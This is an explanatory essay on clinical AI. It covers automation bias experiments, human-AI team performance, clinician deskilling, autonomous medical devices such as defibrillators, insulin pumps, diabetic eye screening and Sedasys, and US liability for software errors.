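Experience helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps determine the patient's next steps. The radiologists believed that the suggested categories they saw came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

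The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%. That group had only five members, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiologists' society that published the study.

These large falls don't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment compared wrong advice with right advice and included no unaided readings. If the least experienced group would have scored 60% alone, a third of its 60-point fall would come from losing the benefit of good advice.

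*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested clinicians using real errors made by commercial software. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided, then read the same cases with the software six weeks later. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the software would be wrong in 28.

The readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the software missed fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. But their median specificity for the 14 normal mammograms that it wrongly flagged rose from 21% to 39%. If they had simply followed the software, its false alarms would have made them less likely to clear these patients, not more.

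One of these normal mammograms suggests why. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, and two did with the software. The software had marked three areas but gave them suspicion scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers. If the software made them less suspicious in general, they would clear more healthy women and miss more cancers, as they did. But they always read the cases without the software first, so some of the change could come from reading them a second time.

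The team also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers the software had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 when working alone. In the opinion piece *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane uses the eye-tracking results to explain the missed cancers. A 6% drop in this rate seems too small to explain much of a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Readers may have looked at a cancer and decided it was nothing.

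### Whether explanations help people spot a bad model

A common proposal is to show clinicians why the software reached its answer, so that they can reject bad reasoning. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 US hospital clinicians, who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. When they saw predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, it fell to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Adding explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind a prediction, raised accuracy only to 63.9%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

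Explanations have added little to good models too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and highlighting the relevant areas brought it to 88.5%. A highlighted area shows which part of the scan the software relied on, but a doctor who doesn't already know what that part means can't tell whether it supports the conclusion.

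### Faulty advice from a language model

Language models give their reasons in fluent prose, which might make their mistakes more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

A 2025 trial showed that doctors with training in AI still followed a language model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians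 Wrong*.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Only half of the recommendations in the faulty set contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably closer to 28 points. The trial had no group working without the model, so it doesn't show whether physicians with the faulty advice did worse than they would have with none.

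### Whether a person and AI together beat the better one alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The second result is a reason to doubt that keeping a doctor in charge of an AI system is safe just because each can catch the other's mistakes.

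People and AI together did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from one earlier study. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. So for every 100 reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. When classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the computer. On a yes-or-no question, overruling the computer improves the overall result only if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements.

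The comparison is slightly unfair to the combination because it uses whichever partner scored higher in each experiment. That partner may have been partly lucky, and hospital managers have to choose before seeing the scores. This is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.54, though.

Language models show the same pattern in medicine. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Part of that gap may come from the researchers' skill in writing the model's prompt. But automation bias can't explain why physicians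 with access to better answers than their own gained so little, because they needed to follow the computer more.

According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. The magazine attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than people. This tendency seems strongest in highly trained experts.

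#### Giving each case to one or the other

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but the predictions did not reliably do so, even though the software was good.

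Agarwal's team compared the radiologists' estimates with what ideal reasoning from the same evidence would give, and found two mistakes. Radiologists gave the software's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. If a faint shadow leads both the radiologist and the software to rate pneumonia as likely, the software's prediction adds much less information than a new blood test would. MYCIN's formula double-counted overlapping evidence in the same way.

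The team concluded that unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either the software or a radiologist, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the software. For example, the software could report the X-rays on which it is very confident, and a radiologist could read the others without seeing its predictions. This is a serious argument for letting software act on some cases, but someone has to know in advance which cases. A biased model like Jabbour's could be wrong with high confidence about the same group of patients every time.

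### How far these results apply in practice

The planted-error experiments used far higher error rates than a hospital would tolerate. The software was wrong on 30% of Dratsch's later mammograms, 47% of Taib's, and half of the faulty set in Pakistan. Participants also worked on invented or old cases and could not question a patient or consult a colleague.

It isn't obvious which way this distorts the results. Repeated errors give people a chance to become suspicious, so they might catch an even smaller share of errors that occur once in a thousand cases. People also miss a larger share of disease as it becomes rarer, according to Wolfe, a Harvard vision researcher quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Rare errors would still do less total harm, even if people caught a smaller share of them.

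There is little evidence from practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for automation bias in a trial with real patients. A classifier performed close to chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But copying would leave little trace if the assessments were mostly what the physicians would have written anyway.

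Training is another possible answer, since many participants had little practice with the tools they were using. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which reports a simulation trial, notes that language models may help doctors more when they come with training or a workflow built around collaboration. Training probably helps doctors make better use of good advice, but the trial in Pakistan suggests that it does much less to protect them from bad advice.

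In Vaccaro's review, people and AI together did somewhat better than either did alone when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. That gain, 0.19 standard deviations, could have been chance, but combining them worked clearly better for these tasks than for choosing between fixed options. Creative work often has a routine part that AI can do while a person handles the rest. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, which is too few to tell whether dividing up a decision this way works.

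Radiologists also often benefit from AI that is right most of the time. An eye-tracking study announced by RSNA (2025) found that AI improved their detection of breast cancer and helped them focus on suspicious areas. For a hospital that will have a radiologist read every mammogram anyway, the useful comparison is between radiologists with and without AI, and there the pooled results favour using AI.

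Another way to combine people and AI is to let them answer separately and pool the answers. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models tended to make different mistakes. Answering separately keeps the benefit of a second opinion, which is lost if the doctor has already copied the AI's answer. However, the best results came from combining several people with several models, and few clinics can spare several doctors for each patient.

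### Loss of skill

A doctor who relies on AI for months might also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible adenomas on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

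That result is worrying because every missed adenoma is a lost chance to prevent a cancer. But the study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors who had used AI with doctors who hadn't, and other things changed over those six months. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. A change in workload or in the mix of patients could explain that drop, but lost skill can't easily explain it unless the AI was making up for only part of the loss.

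Three months is also a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The doctors may have got used to waiting for a box on the screen and searched less actively when it was missing. That habit might disappear after a week without AI, but the study didn't test this. Advice can even improve clinicians' own work. Clinicians at Penda in Nairobi made fewer mistakes on their first attempt after several weeks of warnings from AI Consult.

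### Why clinicians ignore good alerts and follow bad advice

The same doctor may dismiss a correct drug alert and accept a wrong electrocardiogram reading. Much of the difference comes from how often each computer has been right. When most alerts are wrong, dismissing them all is usually right. If a machine's readings are correct 95% of the time and the doctor alone would be right 85% of the time, accepting every reading is more accurate than relying on the doctor. Both habits are fairly sensible on average but fail on every exception. People answering an AI agent's approval prompts could easily get into the habit of approving everything if nearly every request is harmless.

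This makes the problem hard to fix by improving the software. Lyell and colleagues point out that more accurate software produces fewer errors but makes people less likely to notice those that remain. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the computer classifies a case as normal, which is also when a busy doctor would most want to move on to the next case.

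Workload probably matters because checking takes effort. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks and time pressure among the factors that make automation bias more likely, although interruptions had no clear effect in Lyell's experiment. The easiest response to an alert also differs between settings. Hospital doctors can dismiss an alert with a click, while obeying it may mean finding another treatment. Lyell's students could obey an alert by removing the drug, which left no patient untreated, but had to give a reason to override it. This may partly explain why the students obeyed so many false alerts, while hospital doctors dismiss so many real ones.

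The timing of the advice also matters. Most drug alerts appear after a doctor has chosen a drug, while the computer's reading printed on an electrocardiogram is there before the doctor has formed an opinion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation first. Physicians did too, particularly when the recommendation came with a language model's explanation.

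Pesapane therefore tells radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI's, and calls this the easiest protection to put in place. But the radiologist still has to do the whole reading, so the software saves no time. Forming an opinion first also makes good advice easier to reject. Penda's clinicians saw AI Consult's warnings only after typing their own diagnosis or treatment, and they often didn't act on sound warnings.

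## Trials of devices that act without waiting for a clinician

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main pumping chambers quiver instead of beating, and the patient loses consciousness within seconds. No doctor could read a recommendation and respond in time, so the implantable defibrillator acts alone. It was one of the first devices allowed to do so.

The defibrillator sits under the skin, usually with a wire running into the heart, and measures the time between beats. According to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, its detection rule first requires the heart rate to exceed a programmed threshold for a programmed time. The device can then try a burst of rapid pacing, which often ends the abnormal rhythm, or give a shock.

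Large trials found that implanted defibrillators save lives. In MADIT II, Arthur Moss and colleagues (2002) studied 1,232 patients whose hearts were badly weakened after a heart attack. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2% of those with a defibrillator died, compared with 19.8% of the others. In 2005, Gust Bardy's team found that defibrillators lowered the share of heart failure patients who died of any cause within five years by about seven percentage points.

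The device also gives shocks to patients who don't need them. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* reports that 13% of 719 MADIT II patients with defibrillators had at least one inappropriate shock within two years. So for every 100 patients who got the device, roughly six fewer died and 13 received a painful, unnecessary shock. Most people would probably accept that trade. Newer devices have not lowered the rate of inappropriate shocks much. In the later PRAETORIAN trial, about 10% of patients had one in the first year and about 15% within five years.

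Most of these shocks happen because not every fast heartbeat is dangerous. According to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*, atrial fibrillation and other fast rhythms from the heart's upper chambers caused more than 80% of the inappropriate shocks in MADIT II. Patients who received such shocks had twice the risk of death. That alone doesn't prove the shocks caused any deaths, because atrial fibrillation is also more common in sicker hearts.

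The MADIT-RIT trial provided better evidence by comparing defibrillator settings in 1,500 patients. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* recounts that doctors had long programmed the devices to respond quickly and at fairly low heart rates, because they believed that any delay risked sudden death. Conventional settings began treatment at 170 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds. One alternative treated only rates of 200 beats a minute or more, and another waited up to a minute before treating the slower of the fast rhythms. With the higher threshold, inappropriate treatment fell by 79% and deaths by 55%. Only about 50 patients died in the two groups, so the true size of the reduction in deaths is uncertain, but waiting was clearly less dangerous than doctors had feared.

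A second trial, ADVANCE III, compared devices that needed 18 fast beats out of 24 before acting with devices that needed 30 out of 40. At 200 beats a minute, the minimum wait is 5.4 seconds for the first setting and 9 seconds for the second. The longer wait reduced inappropriate shocks and did not cause more fainting.

The older defibrillators had carried out their instructions correctly, but the people who wrote the instructions had misjudged how long the devices should wait before acting. Clinicians could not catch the mistake case by case because no one could review a shock before the device delivered it.

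### Ventilator protocols at LDS Hospital

A ventilator, which breathes for a patient, allows more time for a person to step in. At LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, Alan Morris, Thomas East and colleagues wrote computer protocols for patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. When a new blood oxygen result came in, the computer gave an exact instruction, such as how far to raise the oxygen in the breathing gas and when to test again. A nurse or respiratory therapist then carried it out or declined. When they declined, the researchers looked into why and could rewrite the rule.

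The protocols began as a way to ensure that both groups in a trial received equally careful care. Morris's team wanted to compare ordinary ventilation with a new treatment that removed carbon dioxide from the blood outside the body. In the 1994 results, 33% of the 21 patients given the new treatment survived, compared with 42% of the 19 given ordinary ventilation, a difference that could easily be chance. Overall survival was about four times what older data had predicted, but this may not be due to the protocols, because the rest of intensive care had changed too.

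East and colleagues tested the protocols in a randomised trial of 200 patients at ten US hospitals, published in 1999. The computer issued 38,546 instructions, a little more than one an hour, and staff followed 94% of them. Survival did not clearly differ between the groups, but patients on the protocols had less organ failure and less lung damage from overinflation.

Hospital doctors override most drug alerts, so 94% compliance is unusually high. Most drug alerts appear after a doctor has made a decision, whereas these instructions arrived when somebody had to adjust the ventilator anyway, and they named the new setting. Like override rates, the compliance rate doesn't measure how carefully staff checked the instructions.

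This arrangement falls between advice and action, because the computer chooses the setting and a person makes the change. Intermountain Healthcare, the Utah hospital group that LDS Hospital belonged to, has kept it. *An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation* describes newer protocols in use across Intermountain's 17 adult intensive care units. A physician must first order the protocols. A clinician, usually a respiratory therapist, then receives proposed changes and makes the final decision on each.

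Weaning a patient from a ventilator means gradually reducing the machine's help until the patient can breathe alone. François Lellouche and colleagues (2006) tested an automated weaning system that measured breathing rate, breath size and exhaled carbon dioxide, and adjusted the ventilator's support itself. When the patient seemed ready to come off the ventilator, the system displayed a message, and a clinician decided whether to remove the breathing tube. This division of work was sensible because the system could quickly undo a small cut in support, whereas putting a tube back is risky.

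In that trial of 144 patients, the median time spent weaning fell from five days to three, and total time on the ventilator from 12 days to 7.5. But when Louise Rose's team tried the same approach in 2008 in an Australian unit where experienced specialist nurses already managed weaning closely, it was no faster than the nurses. The machine's advantage in the first trial may have been mainly that it was always at the bedside.

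### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin can lead within hours to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and too much can cause a seizure or coma. Patients have to choose their doses every day, usually with no clinician present. An automated system connects a glucose sensor worn on the body to an insulin pump and sets many of those doses itself.

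Control-IQ, software from the pump maker Tandem Diabetes Care, is a well-studied example. A clinician programs a background rate of insulin, and the software adjusts it every five minutes using a forecast of glucose 30 minutes ahead. Tandem's *Impact of Treatment Values on Control-IQ Technology* (2023) gives the thresholds in milligrams per decilitre. The pump reduces background insulin if the forecast is below 112.5 and stops it if the forecast is below 70. It increases the rate if the forecast is above 160 and can also give a correction dose if it is above 180.

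PANTHER (2023), a guide for clinicians, says the pump makes these automatic corrections at most once an hour and aims for a glucose of 110. The pump gives only 60% of the dose it calculates, according to ManualsHive's *Dexcom Tandem t Instructions Manual*. NHS Forth Valley's *How to Make Control IQ Adjustments* (2026) shows that the newer Control-IQ+ uses the same threshold and target.

#### One cycle with numbers

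Suppose a woman's pump gives her a background rate of 0.8 units of insulin an hour, and each unit lowers her glucose by 50. At 3 pm the sensor reads 175, and the software forecasts 210 for 3:30. No earlier correction is still working. Lowering her glucose from 210 to 110 would take 100 ÷ 50 = 2 units. The pump gives 60% of that, 1.2 units, which should lower her glucose by 60, to about 150. It also raises her background rate slightly, within limits based on her weight and usual daily dose.

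The 0.8 units held back protect her against a bad reading. If the sensor reads 60 too high, she is really heading for 150. The smaller dose would take her to 90, which is safe, but the full dose would take her to 50, which is dangerously low.

At 3:05 the software starts again with a new reading. It can't give another correction until 4 pm, but it will stop the background insulin if the forecast drops below 70. It can't remove the 1.2 units already given, and withholding the background insulin, at 0.8 units an hour, would take an hour and a half to offset them. The limit on the size of a mistaken dose therefore matters more than the pump's ability to stop.

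#### When the sensor fails

If the pump receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it returns to manual mode and delivers the programmed background rate. Automation resumes when the data return. This is safer than stopping insulin, because a person with type 1 diabetes always needs some. For the same reason, PANTHER's guide advises clinicians to consider turning off the pump's "auto-off" setting, which stops all insulin if the user hasn't pressed a button for a set time, 12 hours by default.

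ADCES (2026), in which the US association of diabetes educators compares five systems, reports that the iLet pump has no manual mode. If its sensor fails, the user can type in fingerstick readings and the pump will keep dosing for up to 72 hours. After that it can't deliver insulin until the sensor reconnects, so users need a backup plan.

All five systems still depend on the user to report meals, so users can get extra insulin by reporting food they haven't eaten. ADCES warns users of one system, the MiniMed 780G, not to enter these "fake carbs". The 780G doesn't let users change its suggested mealtime dose, so someone who thinks the dose is too small may report extra food instead.

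#### What the trials found

In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) assigned 112 patients to Control-IQ and 56 to an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor. The main outcome, the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. Patients using Control-IQ also spent 13 fewer minutes a day below 70 than the other group, so the reduction in high readings did not bring more low ones.

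The benefit was larger at night. Between midnight and 6 am, patients using Control-IQ were in range 76% of the time, compared with 59% for the others. During the day, the figures were 70% and 59%. At night there are no meals to report, and the person who would otherwise adjust the pump is asleep.

No patient in either group had an episode of severe low blood sugar, but 112 people used the system for six months, so the trial could have missed a harm that affects up to about one in 37. In March 2019, Brown and colleagues suspended automation after discovering a software error that could stop insulin for several hours or give a wrong dose when delivery restarted. Nobody was seriously harmed. The 33 affected patients used their pumps in manual mode for up to four weeks, until the researchers sent them a corrected version over the internet.

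Later trials also found gains. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven trials of Control-IQ and found a gain of 11.75 points, but no clear reduction in daytime lows. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* reported a gain of 12.4 points in 102 children aged two to five. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, found a gain of 22 points across ten trials with 786 adults.

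These trials mostly measured glucose, and they were too short for more than a few participants to develop the blindness or kidney failure that good glucose control is meant to prevent. Still, glucose is a much better proxy for health than the number of alerts a doctor accepts.

The fallback for when an algorithm isn't running needs as much attention as the algorithm itself. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of a fully automated system in 26 adults on dialysis. One patient had severe hypoglycemia during the automated period, while the algorithm wasn't running.

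#### Patients who switched automation off

In Brown's trial the typical patient had automation on 90% of the time. But when Laurel Messer and colleagues (2020) followed 92 young people who started using the automatic mode of an earlier system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, 28 of them had stopped using that mode within six months. They complained most about calibrating the sensor, the number of alarms, and the time needed to keep the system working.

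The 670G adjusted insulin automatically but kept prompting its user to step in. Similar demands lead doctors to dismiss alerts, but these patients could turn the whole system off. Patients who started with worse glucose control, and so had the most to gain, were more likely to stop using it.

### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Early treatment can save a patient's sight, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. IDx-DR, an AI system from the company IDx, lets a family doctor's clinic screen for the condition without an eye specialist. Staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether it detects more than mild disease. If it does, the patient needs to see a specialist, and if not, the usual advice is another check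 in a year. The software can also reject the photographs as too poor to judge.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took a more detailed set of images, which a specialist reading centre graded without the software. Of the 819 patients with usable results from both, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of them.

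After statistical adjustment, the reported sensitivity was 87.2% and the specificity 90.7%. Nearly three in four of the software's 238 positive results were correct, compared with about one in eight flags from the first version of Epic's sepsis model. But the researchers recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes, so a somewhat larger share of positive results would probably be wrong in an ordinary clinic.

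Forty patients had no grade from the reading centre. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Another 33 patients had photographs the software rejected, and ten of those patients had the disease. Rejecting the photographs was sensible, but a clinic that then sent the patients home without a referral would miss those ten cases.

An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Sensitivity fell about ten points partly because the reading centre's images covered more than twice as much of the retina, which made the test stricter, and partly because clinic staff rather than specialists took the photographs. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs the lower figure.

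The cases the software missed were mostly less advanced, and it flagged all 16 patients with the most severe form of the disease. But it tests for only one disease, and a patient may take a negative result to mean that their eyes are healthy. The software gave a negative result to six of the 11 patients who had a sign of possible glaucoma.

The study measured diagnostic accuracy but did not measure whether patients kept their sight. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, but the independent reading centre and targets agreed in advance reduce the concern about bias. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first time it had allowed an AI system to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

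#### Uptake since 2018

Screening on the spot reaches people who would skip a separate appointment. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that autonomous screening in the ACCESS trial raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed an eye examination to 100%. Part of that result follows from the design, since patients could have the test while already at the clinic, but being able to do so is also the main reason to want such a system.

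Use has grown slowly. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer accepts contractual liability for the system's diagnoses and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it. But a clinic can have the system and hardly use it. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) searched a large US database of insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found only about 15,000 for AI diagnosis of diabetic eye disease.

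The FDA cleared a competing device, EyeArt, in 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of another, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

### Why Sedasys failed

Sedasys, from Johnson & Johnson, sedated patients for colonoscopies and examinations of the upper gut. It used propofol, a drug that works and wears off quickly but can stop a patient's breathing. The US label allows only people trained in general anaesthesia to give propofol. Sedasys was meant to let an ordinary team of a doctor and a nurse give it.

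FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes the safeguards. The doctor or nurse entered a starting dose rate of no more than 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute and had to wait three minutes between increases. The machine prompted the patient by sound and vibration to squeeze a handset, and limited dose increases according to the patient's response. If blood oxygen fell to 92%, the machine paused the drug and later restarted it at a lower rate. If breathing stopped or oxygen fell further, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it.

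The machine acted only on signs that usually meant too much sedation. For other alarms, such as low blood pressure, it alerted the clinician and didn't change the dose, because low blood pressure can have causes that less propofol won't fix.

In a randomised trial of 1,000 patients, blood oxygen fell below 90% for more than 15 seconds in 5% of colonoscopy patients sedated by Sedasys, compared with 15% of those in the comparison group. For upper gut examinations, the main measure of oxygen loss did not clearly improve. Sedasys gave propofol, while the comparison group received a sedative from the Valium family with an opioid, so the trial can't separate the effect of the machine from the effect of the drug. Sedasys produced more episodes of sedation deeper than intended, though they were brief.

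AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reports that the FDA refused to approve Sedasys in 2010, against the advice of its outside panel. The FDA approved the device in 2013 on condition that an anaesthesia professional was immediately available on site. It could have lifted that condition after two further studies, but in one of them, a single confirmed failure to respond to an alarm among 866 patients would have kept the condition in place.

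Sales began in October 2014. Four hospitals were using the machine by mid-2015, according to Gizmodo. Johnson & Johnson gave up on it in March 2016. Outpatient Surgery's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* quotes the company as saying it wanted to invest in faster-growing products.

Accounts of the failure emphasise different causes. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) blames slow adoption partly on a campaign by the American Society of Anesthesiologists, whose members the machine would have replaced. It puts the cost of sedation at $150 to $200 with Sedasys and $2,000 without it. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, give clinical reasons. The machine could automatically lower the dose but not raise it, its dosing was too slow for short procedures, and it was approved only for moderate sedation,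 when many doctors and patients wanted deeper sedation.

Sedasys probably failed mainly for financial reasons. A hospital that must keep an anaesthesia professional on site saves much less by not having one in the room, and if the machine also slows down a busy clinic, the remaining saving may disappear. *Case study*, from the US government statistics agency NCSES, also concludes that most hospitals would not have benefited financially. A serious recall in May 2015 can't have helped, but ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* attributes it to disinfectants damaging the control unit's plastic. The published trial gives little reason to think that Sedasys failed because it hurt patients.

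Sedasys also did not meet Jamieson and Goldfarb's condition that the surrounding work should barely change. It changed who could do the job and who got paid for it, while an insulin pump mostly took over unpaid work that patients had been doing themselves, including at night.

### Conditions for letting a device act

The devices have much in common. The table compares four of them on six conditions that would make it safer to let software act.

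| Condition | Defibrillator | Insulin pump | Eye screening | Sedasys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One measured quantity | Heart rhythm, mainly its rate | Glucose | Photographs of the retina | No: oxygen, breathing and responsiveness |
| Fast feedback | Seconds | Five minutes, though insulin works for hours | No: often a year | Seconds |
| Few permitted actions | Pace, shock or wait | Change the rate or add a correction | Refer, rescreen or reject the images | Lower or stop the drug, or add oxygen |
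| Limits on harm | Rate and time thresholds | Reduced doses, at most one correction an hour | A false alarm leads to an examination, not treatment | Dose ceilings and waiting times |
| Safe fallback | Emergency care, often too late | Programmed background rate | An eye specialist | Stop the drug |
| Trial of the whole system | Yes, for survival | Yes, for glucose | Yes, for accuracy | Yes, against other drugs |

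A device that relies on a single measurement is easier to build and test, but it matters more whether the measurement shows when the device needs to act. Heart rate is simple to measure but doesn't reliably separate a deadly rhythm from a harmless one, which is why so many patients received shocks they didn't need. Sedasys used several measurements and seems to have handled them well.

Feedback has to be fast compared with how quickly a mistake becomes harmful. In eye screening it can be slow. If the software misses a case, nobody may find out until the next examination, and the software gets no feedback from the error. This is tolerable because the disease usually progresses slowly and the patient can be screened again. For insulin, a year's delay would be far too long, and even five minutes is safe only because each dose is small.

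Restricting a device to a few actions limits the ways it can go wrong, but can also make it less useful. Sedasys could correct too much sedation but not too little, so a clinician still had to watch for discomfort and raise the dose. The protocols at LDS Hospital instead let the computer choose from a wide range of settings but left every action to a person.

The right fallback depends on the treatment. Stopping propofol is usually safe because the drug wears off in minutes, but stopping insulin can put someone in hospital. A general rule that software should shut down when uncertainty is high would therefore protect a patient on propofol but endanger one on insulin. A defibrillator has hardly any fallback, which is acceptable because a patient in ventricular fibrillation who is far from help would usually die without the device.

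A trial of the whole system is the hardest requirement to keep meeting. MADIT II showed that defibrillators save lives, but researchers took another decade to find that devices on the usual settings were giving many unnecessary treatments. IDx locked its software before the eye trial began, so the results apply to a known version. Researchers corrected the fault in Control-IQ during its trial, and patients could hardly have waited for a new six-month trial of the corrected version. Any device that receives updates will sooner or later treat patients with software that no trial has tested.

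## Liability and regulation: statutes, court cases and mock juries

A patient who is hurt because a clinician followed bad advice from software usually sues the clinician. If the software acted alone, there may be no clinician's decision to sue over, so the maker becomes the more natural defendant. US law roughly follows this pattern, though it sometimes leaves an injured patient with nobody to sue.

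### Who pays when the software is wrong

The usual claim against a doctor is malpractice. The patient must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor's conduct fell below the standard of care, and that this caused the injury (Mello and Guha, 2024, *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*). Courts generally set the standard by what other specialists would have done, so a doctor who followed faulty software can still win if following it was reasonable.

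A patient who sues the maker usually brings a product liability claim and must show that the product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings. Most states also require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design was possible. Courts have hesitated to apply these rules to software because it isn't a physical object. They have also long treated published advice differently from products. In 1991 a US appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, though the judges suggested that faulty software might count as a product.

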